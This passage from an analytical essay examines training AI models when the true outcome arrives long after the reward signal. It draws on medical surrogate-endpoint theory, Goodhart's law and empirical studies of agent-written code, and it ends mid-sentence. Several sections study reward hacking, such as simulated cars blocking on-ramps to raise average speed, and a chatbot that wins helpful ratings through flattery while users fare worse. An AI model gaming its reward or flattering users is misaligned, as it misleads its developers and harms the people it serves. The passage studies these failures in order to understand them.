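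These studies cover drugs that succeeded. Failures often become clear years before an approval would be possible, for example when a candidate drug harms its first volunteers. A developer who rewarded a model based on the results available after three years would therefore see many failures and hardly any approvals.

### The delay ratio

The delay ratio compares the wait for an outcome with the speed of the training loop:

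delay ratio = outcome delay ÷ loop cadence

The ratio of outcome delay to cycle time is the number of cycles the loop completes before the outcome is known. It is roughly the number of versions between the one that acted and the one that could learn from the result. With Cursor's five-hour cycle, a 40-day (960-hour) delay gives a ratio of 960 ÷ 5 = 192, a one-year delay about 1,750, and a ten-year delay about 17,500. The ratio depends on the loop as well as the task. At R1-Zero's pace of one update every 69 seconds, a one-year delay would give a ratio of about 457,000.

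In the table, "assumed" marks a round number chosen to illustrate the arithmetic, not a measurement. The ratios are for a five-hour loop.

| Task | Earliest usable signal | Target outcome | Outcome delay | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with unit tests | Test result | Correct output on the tested cases | A few seconds (*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*) | Under 0.001 |
| Agent purchases and messages | Order confirmation or sent message | The right goods arrive, or the message causes no trouble | 30 days (assumed) | 144 |
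| Shopping advice | Rating on the same day | The buyer is still content with the product | 90 days (assumed) | 432 |
| Code maintenance | Tests and review | The code needs no further repair | About 90 days for half of the repairs made within three years (Beale) | 432 |
| Tutoring | Quiz after the lesson | Exam result at the end of the year | 1 year (assumed) | 1,750 |
| Medical advice | Rating by a doctor or patient | Better health | 2 years (assumed) | 3,500 |
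| Business advice | The client's approval | Higher profits | 3 years (assumed) | 5,300 |
| Security of kernel code | Review and automated scans | No exploitable flaw | 3.1 to 3.4 years for flaws fixed in 2022–25 (Beale) | 5,400 to 6,000 |
| Security of npm packages | Review and automated scans | No exploitable flaw | 59 months to a fix (*Original Sin of npm*) | 8,600 |
| Research ideas | An expert's opinion | Results that other researchers build on | 5 years (assumed) | 8,800 |
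| Drug candidates | Laboratory test | A medicine that patients can get | 9.3 years from the first human trial (AJMC) | 16,300 |
| Career advice | The user's thanks | A career the user is glad to have chosen | 10 years (assumed) | 17,500 |

Each assumed figure depends on the outcome chosen. A tutor's pupils might sit the exam next month, and a business might see the effect of a new price within a week. Delays also vary within a row. A wrong parcel is obvious on arrival, but companies have learned of some harmful agent actions only months later.

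In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the oldest data was five versions old, which corresponds to 25 hours in this loop. Of the twelve rows, only unit-tested code is within that range. A ratio of 1,750 corresponds to about a year, which is how long Anthropic guarantees its current models after release. For medical advice and the rows below it, the model that did the task may no longer be in service when the outcome arrives.

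### Wei's speed condition

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how easily people can verify solutions. His criteria include the time verification takes. A task suits training if people agree on what a good solution is, can check any solution within a few seconds, and can check many at once. It also helps if the check is closely tied to quality and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

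Wei thus separates disagreement from speed, but his speed condition combines the labour of checking an answer with the delay before the outcome is known, and these need different remedies. Wei points out that people can make checking easier by preparing in advance, for example with an answer key or a set of test cases. This works well for labour, but when the outcome is delayed, somebody has to wait for it before there is a key. An answer key for diets would consist of finished trials, and it would cover only diets that people had already tried.

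The limit of a few seconds is also stricter than training requires, since Cursor's model improved on feedback that took up to an hour to arrive. But the condition does describe well what developers have found easy. Wei notes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past decade allow fast checks. High scores on them are therefore weak evidence about tasks in the lower half of the table.

### What waiting costs

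Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat delay as a cost. In their model, a firm can use AI agents safely on a task only if a person can afford to verify the result. The cost of verifying task i is

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) ÷ S_nm

- w is the expert's wage, or more exactly the value of what else the expert could do with the time.
- t_fb(i) is the feedback latency, the time until the truth about the outcome reveals itself. It is milliseconds for an error that a compiler detects and years for a venture capital investment.
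- S_nm is the stock of human experience. The subscript stands for "non-measurable", because this is knowledge that nobody has yet turned into a metric.

A firm verifies the work if c_H(i) is below its budget B, which requires experience S_nm to be greater than w × t_fb(i) ÷ B. If the latency t_fb(i) doubles, the firm needs twice as much experience or twice the budget.

Taken literally, the formula gives implausible costs. Suppose the engineer who approved the shop's database earns $100 an hour. Nine months is 6,570 hours, so with S_nm set to 1, verification costs $657,000, even though the review may have taken an hour. When latency is near zero, verification costs almost nothing, even if somebody has to read 50,000 lines of code.

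Catalini and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They count the whole period in which an error remains undetected, because the person who approved the work stays liable for it. An investor is "on the hook" for years even if the active work takes days. Liability is a real cost and does grow with time, but the wage is the wrong rate for it. A more natural formula would be

cost = w × hours of checking + expected loss per month × months until discovery

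Suppose the design has a one-in-ten chance of being bad, and a bad design costs the shop $1,000 a month from the start. Nine months of exposure then cost $900 on average, and the review adds $100. If engineers' wages doubled, the review would cost $200, but the exposure would still cost $900. The paper's formula would double the whole $1,000.

Latency (t_fb) should multiply the wage (w) when each open case takes up part of an expert's capacity. A venture capitalist can look after perhaps ten companies at a time, so each investment takes up a tenth of that capacity until it succeeds or fails, and costs w × t_fb ÷ 10. This has the same form as the paper's formula, with the number of cases an expert can handle at once in place of experience. A code reviewer can have thousands of approved changes open at once, since most need no further work, so the cost of waiting per change is tiny.

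Dividing by experience is also doubtful. Catalini and colleagues justify it by saying that experts can intuit or simulate a distant outcome without waiting for it. An experienced engineer might well have predicted trouble from the merged tables, but a prediction is an early signal and doesn't make the outcome arrive sooner. Kernel developers are experienced and review the core parts of the kernel most closely. Yet Beale found that when detection improved in 2026, quarterly fixes to older code in those parts rose to 4.5 times their earlier number, compared with 3.4 times for drivers, the code that controls particular devices.

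The model's main prediction, which doesn't depend on the exact formula, is that firms have a growing incentive to use agents on work they cannot afford to verify. Agents become cheap as computing grows, but slow outcomes still take as long to observe. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely adopted AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds.

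### Outcomes that arrive in stages

The outcome delay for porting a program depends on which outcome is measured. For the large program, there is almost no delay in finding out whether the port behaves like the original. But Redwood Research found that the code its agents wrote was of low quality, and poor code starts to cost money when someone next has to change it. A security flaw in the same program might be discovered five years later.

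Even one kind of outcome can take anywhere from days to years to appear. Beale found that fixes to the kernel needed an average of 0.084 later repairs each within three years. Of these repairs, 29% came in the first 30 days, 49% within 90 days and 76% within a year. The total grows roughly with the logarithm of time. Tripling the wait from 30 to 90 days added 0.017 repairs per fix, and tripling it from one year to three added 0.020. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found a similar spread among security fixes that had failed to solve the problem. Developers detected most of them within 50 to 200 days, but missed a spelling error in one for 1,564 days.

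Because the wait has no natural end, a developer has to decide how long code must go without trouble before it counts as sound. With a limit of 90 days, the developer would miss about half of the repairs that the kernel fixes needed within three years. But most of the fixes never needed repair, so the developer would misjudge at most about 4% of them. The shop's database would have passed a limit of 90 days, or even eight months.

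Drug development has distinct stages. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 2.3 years for phase I, which mainly tests safety, 3.6 for phase II, 3.3 for phase III and 1.3 for regulatory review, for a total of 10.5 years. The phase I result is the target outcome if a researcher wants to know whether a molecule is safe enough for further trials. It is an early signal of whether the molecule will become a medicine, which takes about eight more years to find out.

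## What makes an early signal a valid stand-in for a late outcome

Drug trials would take much longer if they all had to count deaths. Researchers therefore often measure something that changes earlier, such as tumour size, and call it a surrogate endpoint. AI developers are in the same position under premises 3 and 4, because the reward has to come from an early signal that can fail to predict the late outcome. Medical statisticians have worked for more than 35 years on when a surrogate can replace the endpoint that matters.

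### The Prentice condition

In the 1980s, researchers often justified a surrogate by showing that it correlated well with the true endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter standard: a comparison of treatments on the surrogate must be a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. For this to work, the surrogate has to capture every route by which the treatment affects the true endpoint:

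P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Here W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true endpoint. If S is a valid surrogate, then once a doctor knows S, also learning W doesn't change the probability of Y. Prentice wrote this condition for death rates over time, and *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a modern version close to the one here. S must also predict Y, since otherwise we couldn't infer anything about Y from an effect on S.

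Suppose two cancer drugs shrink tumours equally well, but one also damages the heart. Patients with tumours of the same size then have different chances of survival depending on the drug, so tumour size does not meet the condition. It might meet the condition for two other drugs. Prentice stresses that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower it, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol.

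Even defining the early signal can be hard. To judge breast cancer screening sooner, researchers might count advanced cancers instead of deaths. Their definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women without such a cancer have almost no risk of dying from the disease. It must also be narrow enough that women who do have one face the same risk whether or not they went to screening. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

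Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet his criteria. In a large trial on preventing heart disease, the intervention and control groups differed in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but deaths from heart disease did not differ as expected. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trials that use surrogates, calls the Prentice criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

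For a language model, the treatment is the policy:

P(Y | S, new policy) = P(Y | S, old policy)

For the furniture shop, the condition requires that database designs that pass the tests and get the reviewer's approval be equally easy to extend, no matter which version of the agent wrote them. Every update produces a new policy, which is strictly a new treatment. Prentice accepts that evidence for a surrogate may carry over to closely related treatments, so it is reasonable to trust a proxy across a few small updates but much less reasonable to trust it across 10,000.

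### Good cases and good policies

Suppose users of a chatbot rate each reply as helpful or not, and the developer asks them 90 days later whether they have solved their problem. A new policy raises the share of helpful ratings from 50% to 80%. The developer has 90-day results only for the old policy and uses them to predict the results for the new one.

| | Old policy | New policy, predicted | New policy, actual |
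|---|---|---|---|
| Users who rate the reply helpful | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Of these, users who solve their problem | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Of the rest, users who solve their problem | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| All users who solve their problem | 55% | 64% | 54% |

The prediction is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. It relies on the Prentice condition by assuming that a helpful rating means the same under both policies. But the extra helpful ratings came from flattery, so the true figure is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. The outcome therefore fell by one point even though the proxy rose by 30 points.

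A proxy has case-level association when, among the outputs of one policy, those that score higher on the proxy also do better on the target outcome. The chatbot's ratings have this association under both policies, since users who gave a helpful rating were 30 percentage points more likely to solve their problem. A proxy has policy-level validity when a change of policy that raises the proxy also raises the target outcome, which did not happen with the ratings here. With more conversations from the old policy, the developer could have estimated the 70% and 40% solution rates more precisely, but could not have learned that both would drop under the new policy.

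Medicine has the same distinction. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, describe methods that separate "individual-level association" from "trial-level surrogacy", which concerns whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the true endpoint. Athey and colleagues point out that the Prentice condition has no testable implications when data on treatments and data on late outcomes come from separate groups of people. The chatbot's developer is in this position until the first 90-day results for the new policy arrive. The prediction of 64% also requires what Athey and colleagues call comparability. If the new policy attracts users with harder problems, for example, the old rates won't apply to them even if the replies contain no flattery.

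Out of every 1,000 users, 550 solve their problem with the old policy and 540 with the new one. If flattery had changed only the ratings, the total would have stayed at 550, so at least ten users must have done worse because of the new replies. The number could be as high as 460 if the new policy also helped 450 users who would not have solved their problem with the old one. We can't tell the exact number from these totals, because each user saw a reply from only one policy. Liu and colleagues handle the same missing information in clinical trials by assuming the worst case within a range of possibilities that fit the data. When the data don't rule out that the surrogate predicts the wrong direction of effect, their measure of its value shrinks towards zero.

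### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true endpoint, yet the treatment makes the true endpoint worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that satisfy several earlier formal definitions. Knowing that both effects are positive is therefore not enough to predict whether the treatment helps or harms.

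The paradox can occur even when the Prentice condition holds exactly. Suppose a chatbot's users give one, three or five stars, and that under either policy, 20% of one-star users, 70% of three-star users and 75% of five-star users solve their problem. The old policy gets one star from 10% of users, three from 80% and five from 10%, so the average is 3.0 stars and 65.5% of users solve their problem. The new policy gets one star from 30% and five from 70%. The average rises to 3.8 stars, but only 58.5% solve their problem. Five-star users are only slightly more likely than three-star users to solve their problem, so the extra five-star ratings raise the average without making up for the extra one-star users, most of whom don't solve theirs.

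*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude the paradox. In terms of policies, they are:

1. Under each policy, a higher score on the proxy goes with a better late outcome.
2. The new policy does at least as well across the whole range of scores: P(S_new > s) ≥ P(S_old > s) for every score s.
3. Among cases with the same score, the late outcome is at least as good under the new policy.

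The star ratings violate condition 2, since the share of users who give more than one star falls from 90% to 70%. Flattery violates condition 3. Condition 3 is easier to meet than the Prentice condition, because it lets the new policy do better in ways the proxy misses. A developer can check condition 2 as soon as the ratings come in, but checking condition 3 requires late outcomes from the new policy, which the developer doesn't have.

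One response is to estimate the risk. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) calculates the probability of the paradox in a new study when the relation between surrogate and outcome may differ from the one in an earlier study. In the chatbot example, the higher ratings would correspond to a nine-point gain in the solution rate if the old relation held, so the outcome gets worse if the solution rates of both groups drop by more than nine points. Suppose the developer expects both rates to shift by the same amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ten points. The probability of the paradox is then about 18%, or about 4% if the standard deviation is five points. Setting the mean to zero assumes that the relation is as likely to improve as to deteriorate.

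### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The standard medical example is ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that patients with more of these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and that regulators approved a drug because it reduced them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the arrhythmias after a heart attack saved lives.

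According to the trial record published by Veeva, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 to test the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Patients first took a drug openly so that doctors could find out who responded to it. Only those who responded entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

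The organisers stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch's final count shows that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 90% of patients on the drugs were alive after one year, against 95% on placebo. The drugs also increased the kind of death they were meant to prevent. After a year, 93% of patients on them were free of cardiac arrest or death from arrhythmia, against 96% on placebo. The organisers stopped the moricizine part in August 1991, also because of excess deaths.

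The trial admitted only patients whose arrhythmias the drugs had suppressed, so a failure to suppress them probably does not explain the deaths. The drugs must have affected survival by some route that the arrhythmia count did not capture, and the Prentice condition requires that no such route exist. The case-level association was real, but doctors who relied on it more than doubled their patients' risk of death. The trial is famous because its surrogate failed, so it does not show how often surrogates fail. The organisers discovered the harm because they counted deaths in both groups, and would have missed it if they had counted only irregular beats.

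### How training selects for the proxy

Training changes the policy after every batch of rewards, in whatever direction raises the proxy, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same throughout a trial, regardless of the heart monitor readings. The difference is one of degree, because drug companies also use early measurements to choose among candidate molecules. But R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of such selection, each starting from the result of the last.

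Suppose 2% of the old chatbot's replies are empty flattery, too few to have much effect on the correlation between ratings and solved problems. If users rate 95% of these replies helpful but only 60% of the useful ones, each update tends to raise the share of flattery relative to useful replies. Eventually most replies are flattery, and a helpful rating no longer does much to predict whether the user will solve the problem. A developer who trains a policy on ratings should therefore expect the relation between ratings and solved problems to weaken, so the mean of zero in the risk estimate above is too optimistic.

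This is an instance of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes the typical pattern in training on human preferences. Performance on the true objective first improves along with the proxy score, then gets worse while the proxy score continues to rise. In one experiment, researchers split a set of human preferences in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a chatbot using one reward model and tested it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score no longer carried over to the second's, although both models were fitted to the same kind of data.

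*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. The two correlate under ordinary human driving. After training on speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone behind them stood still. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. Training on the proxy also brought the true reward below the base policy's in the four other simulations, although most of these were already known examples of reward hacking.

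They also prove a bound on how badly things can go:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. Each case has a ratio, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The divergence is the average of this ratio over the new policy's cases, minus one. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

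For the chatbot, r is 0.30 and the proxy gain is 0.6 standard deviations, so the bound rules out a loss only if χ² is at most 0.40. Raising helpful ratings from 50% to 80% requires a χ² of at least 0.36, which leaves little room for any other change. The flattering policy has a χ² of 0.42 over the four combinations of rating and result, so the bound does not rule out a loss.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy reward minus a penalty for diverging from the base policy. In the traffic simulation, this brought the true reward to −1,150, much better than the base policy and close to the −930 reached by training on the true reward. A proxy that fails under heavy optimisation can thus be useful under light optimisation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that the method keeps the policy close to the base policy when the proxy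 is weakly correlated with the true reward.

This penalty is hard to use with late outcomes for two reasons. The published results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, but a developer who has to wait 90 days for the true reward cannot try many strengths. The bound also weakens quickly for long outputs, because χ² averages the same probability ratios that become extreme when a developer reweights stale data. After thousands of updates, the bound may guarantee nothing.

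### Errors that do little harm, and some that help

Not every error in a reward damages training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study graders that make random mistakes. Everything depends on

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

where the true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the grader passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it passes. In their model, the share p of wrong outputs changes at a rate proportional to −J × p²(1 − p)². If J is positive, wrong outputs die out, and noise only slows this down. If J is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point at J = 0 when they trained a small model to write Python programs with artificial noise in the reward.

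Developers can apparently tolerate a lot of verifier error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results for many combinations of error rates, mostly from a single run each. The best average score on unit tests was 0.892 with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, and 0.869 with 30% of each.

The chatbot is a case where this reassurance fails. If a helpful rating is treated as a noisy test of whether the user will solve the problem, then under the old policy 64% of the replies that lead to a solution pass the test, as do 33% of those that don't. J is 0.30, so the theory predicts improvement. Under the new policy J is still 0.19, but the outcome is worse. The theory uses one false-positive rate for all wrong outputs, whereas flattering replies pass far more often than other useless ones, and training can shift the policy towards them.

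Errors in real test suites aren't random either, because a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect on training. One group of models trained on 250 programming tasks with the original tests, about three per task, and another trained on the same tasks with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. After 400 updates, the second group scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on new tasks, and the likely upper limit on its advantage was 0.75 points. The weak tests had still rewarded many wrong programs. Of the programs that passed them but failed the extra tests, close to half had real bugs, and the rest failed because of flaws in the extra tests.

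The models had produced the same kinds of mistakes before training, and these did not become more common. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there may have been no general trick to learn, whereas flattery is a single habit that works on many tasks. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues inserted systematic false positives. The results ranged from training getting stuck to complete collapse, depending on the pattern of the errors rather than their overall rate. Zhang's own models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and the run was short, at 400 updates, so larger models might still learn to exploit weak tests.

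Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which errors matter. They compare training on a proxy with training on the true reward, and sort the errors by their effect on the true reward:

| Error in the reward | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score below the policy's starting average | The output isn't the best one, and similar outputs don't score highly | Usually harmless |
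| Wrong score for a very improbable output | The output is improbable enough for the length of training | Harmless |
| Score too low for a mediocre output | The policy produces it more often than the best output | Can speed up learning |
| Middling score for a bad output | The policy produces it more often than the best output | Can slow learning |
| Bad output scores above the best one | None | Can cause reward hacking |

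A grading error can help training. Suppose the best output is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre one. Accurate rewards first push the policy towards the mediocre output, because it is common and better than average. The best output then becomes so rare that the policy may take an extremely long time to find it again. A grader that wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1 prevents this delay.

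Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for meeting each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that met both let it learn both. But in other cases partial rewards worked better. The proofs also rely on strong simplifying assumptions, including a simple kind of policy and a single input.

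In the second row of the table, the starting probability that counts as low enough shrinks exponentially with training time. An error such as flattery, even if the original model rarely makes it, can therefore be harmless in a short run but matter in a long one.

A more accurate reward model also does not necessarily produce a better language model. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 different reward models, using another reward model to stand in for the true reward. The usual accuracy score, which counts how often a reward model ranks outputs correctly, poorly predicted which one would produce the largest gain in true reward. A revised score that ignores errors likely to be harmless usually did better, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4.

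To classify an error with certainty, a developer needs to know the true reward. For the shop's database, the true reward depends on changes the owner hasn't thought of yet, so on the day of the redesign nobody could tell whether the high reward for merged tables was correct or an error that invites reward hacking.

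## Code: what tests, review and early edits say about later maintenance

Early signals are easiest to compare with late outcomes in software, because version-control systems record every change with its date and author. Researchers can look up what programmers later did to code that passed review in 2025. A developer who trained an agent on tasks like the furniture shop's could use as early signals whether the tests pass, whether a reviewer accepts the change and, in a loop like Cursor's, whether the edit is still there an hour later.

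### From passing tests to acceptance

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a change that should solve the problem, and a program runs tests on it. In a real project, the change would then go to a maintainer, who decides whether to merge it into the main version. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these two standards. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.)

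METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests, without knowing who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%.

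After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the reported problem. The agents had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR notes that later models might have different results.

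For training, it matters more whether a model that improves on the tests also improves by the maintainers' judgment. Both rates rose from the older models to the newer ones, which is some evidence of policy-level validity. But acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. That estimate is shaky, and it falls to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when the analysis includes only models that led the field at release. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet gives a clearer reason for concern. Acceptance went up a lot, but so did the number of changes that passed the tests and still failed to resolve the issue.

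Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests can fail a correct solution that works differently. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 of the problems and found a valid change for only one.

### From acceptance to maintenance

Reviewers notice poor style and awkward design that tests miss, but they too decide before anyone has maintained the code. Their decisions are also inconsistent, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. They often disagreed only about finishing touches, and rated about 85% of these changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

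Testing whether acceptance predicts easy maintenance is hard because a rejected change has no later maintenance to measure. But some projects merge changes without review, and Xia and Miller (2026) used this difference between projects in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* They followed code by people and agents in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. For each project, they calculated how quickly programmers changed or deleted agents' lines compared with human lines. Where the share of unreviewed changes was 10 percentage points higher, this relative rate was about 6% higher.

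The result is consistent with review catching code that would soon need more work, but it is weak evidence. Projects that skip review may be careless in other ways, and the six project characteristics analyzed together explained only 6% of the variation. Xia and Miller also expected agent code to last longer in projects that put more of their effort into tests. The estimate suggested the opposite, but it was so imprecise that there may be no relation.

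### Asking another programmer to extend the code

An experiment can avoid the wait for later maintenance by assigning a maintenance task straight away. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) did this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

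The second group's task resembled the one at the furniture shop, where other people had to add features to a design they had not chosen. Borg and colleagues found no significant difference between code written with an assistant and code written without one, either in the time the second group needed or in the quality of the result. In the first phase, using an assistant had cut the median completion time by 30.7%. If the assistants had saved time by leaving work for the next programmer, some of that extra work should have appeared in the second phase, but the study did not detect any.

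The experiment took place in late 2024, mostly before coding agents came into use. People using an assistant still chose the design themselves, while the shop's agent chose its own. Extending one application once is also a mild test, because a poor design can cause more problems as more code comes to depend on it.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) repeats the test but has the agent extend its own code. Each task comes in stages, and at every stage the specification changes and the agent must extend the program it wrote at the stage before. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, and the agent never sees the tests, because either could otherwise hint at a good design. An agent that merged the tables at the first stage would have to work with the merged tables when the second delivery address came up. Most coding benchmarks would miss this problem because they give the agent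 a complete specification and test it once. But *SlopCodeBench* still relies on guesses about which changes real customers will ask for.

### How long merged lines last

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged changes in 215 open-source projects, leaving out third-party and automatically generated code. It tracked each line until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, so there were at least five months to observe each line. The study compared human code with code from "supervised assistants" (mainly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex), which work on tasks that a developer starts and reviews, and with code from Devin, which is sold as an autonomous engineer.

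| | Human code | Supervised assistants | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines modified within 14 days | 9.6% | 8.3% | 12.0% |
| Lines modified by the end of 2025 | 34.5% | 24.1% | 38.0% |
| Hazard ratio against human code in the same project | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 95% confidence interval | – | 0.65–0.87 | 0.82–1.11 |

The hazard ratio is the chance that somebody modifies a previously unchanged agent line on a given day, divided by the same chance for a human line. The ratio was 0.83 for all agents together and 0.76 for supervised assistants, whose lines were therefore 24% less likely than human lines to change on a given day. Devin's interval includes 1, so the data are consistent with no difference between its lines and human lines.

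These figures count every merged change equally. When each line counted equally instead, a few huge changes dominated the results and no difference was statistically significant.

Little of this was visible in early edits. Half of the lines that somebody modified had lasted more than about 40 days, and only about 30% of the modifications came in the first two weeks. The hazard ratio for all agents, relative to human code, was 1.01 in those two weeks, 0.85 from then to day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. A developer comparing the two after two weeks would have seen almost no difference, but by the end of the year would have concluded that agent code lasts longer.

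A reward based on whether an edit survives for an hour covers a far shorter period still. Cursor starts timing when the model suggests the edit, before anyone has merged it, so its reward probably catches many bad suggestions that never appear in this study.

The assistants may not account for all of the late difference. Their changes had a median merge date about ten weeks later than the human changes, so their later months fell in a different part of the year. When Rahman and colleagues compared only code from the same project and month, the assistants' ratio was 0.96, but few projects had both kinds of code in the same month, so the estimate is imprecise.

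### Predicting modifications on the day of the merge

If a developer could predict on the first day how long code would last, the prediction could serve as a reward. Rahman and colleagues used machine-learning models to predict whether a file changed by an agent would next be modified within a day, a week, a month or later. The models used facts known at the merge, such as the file's age, its recent changes and the author's record in the project.

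The best model had a macro F1 score of 0.31, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.25. It could therefore barely predict on the day of the merge when somebody would modify the code.

It was easier to predict whether somebody would modify a file. Given one file that was later modified and one that was not, a simple formula based on size and recent changes picked the modified one 78% of the time. Models that used the words in the code were right 70% of the time. They could barely predict which of the agent's lines would change, and did no better than a rule that picked the longest lines.

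The best predictor was therefore how often the file was already being edited, which had little to do with the agent's work. A reward based on it would depend mostly on which files the agent edited, so the agent could earn more by working on rarely edited files without writing better code.

### More repairs, or just more changes?

Xia and Miller also found no clear overall difference in how soon programmers modified agent and human lines. The hazard ratio was 1.11 (interval 0.85 to 1.45). But when they counted only corrective changes, such as bug fixes and security fixes, the ratio was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

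Automatic scanners also found 1.51 times as many serious security weaknesses per line in the agents' code. When agents had written 10 percentage points more of a project's code, the odds that a change in the next month was corrective were 8% higher. This doesn't prove that the agents caused the extra repairs, because busy projects may both use more agents and find more bugs.

Bug fixes were most frequent in the first few weeks for both agents' and people's code, and the rate for agents' code was higher by about the same margin before and after day 21. In this data set, counting bug fixes for three weeks would have shown a higher rate for agents' code, as counting them for up to a year did. Early bug fixes may predict later ones better than early changes of any kind predict later changes, but one comparison between agents and people is not enough to rely on.

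Other studies compared agents' and people's code over shorter periods. Rahman and colleagues report that Popescu and colleagues checked the first commit (a recorded set of edits) of each pull request after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits were slightly more likely than agents' commits to keep all their lines. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.68% of agents' pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's.

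Depending on the study, agent code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or not as long. The studies differ in their methods as well as in the projects, agents and dates they cover.

### Eighty-eight analyses of the same code

To separate these explanations, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, reanalyzed the code from their first study using different methods. They ran 88 analyses, 44 for the supervised assistants and 44 for Devin. Each relied on defensible choices, such as how to follow a line when its file is renamed, whether to count lines or whole blocks, and whether to compare code only within the same project.

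For the assistants, the choices changed the size of the difference but rarely its direction, with a hazard ratio below 1 in 42 of the 44 analyses. The effect came mainly from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same projects.

For Devin, the choices decided the answer:

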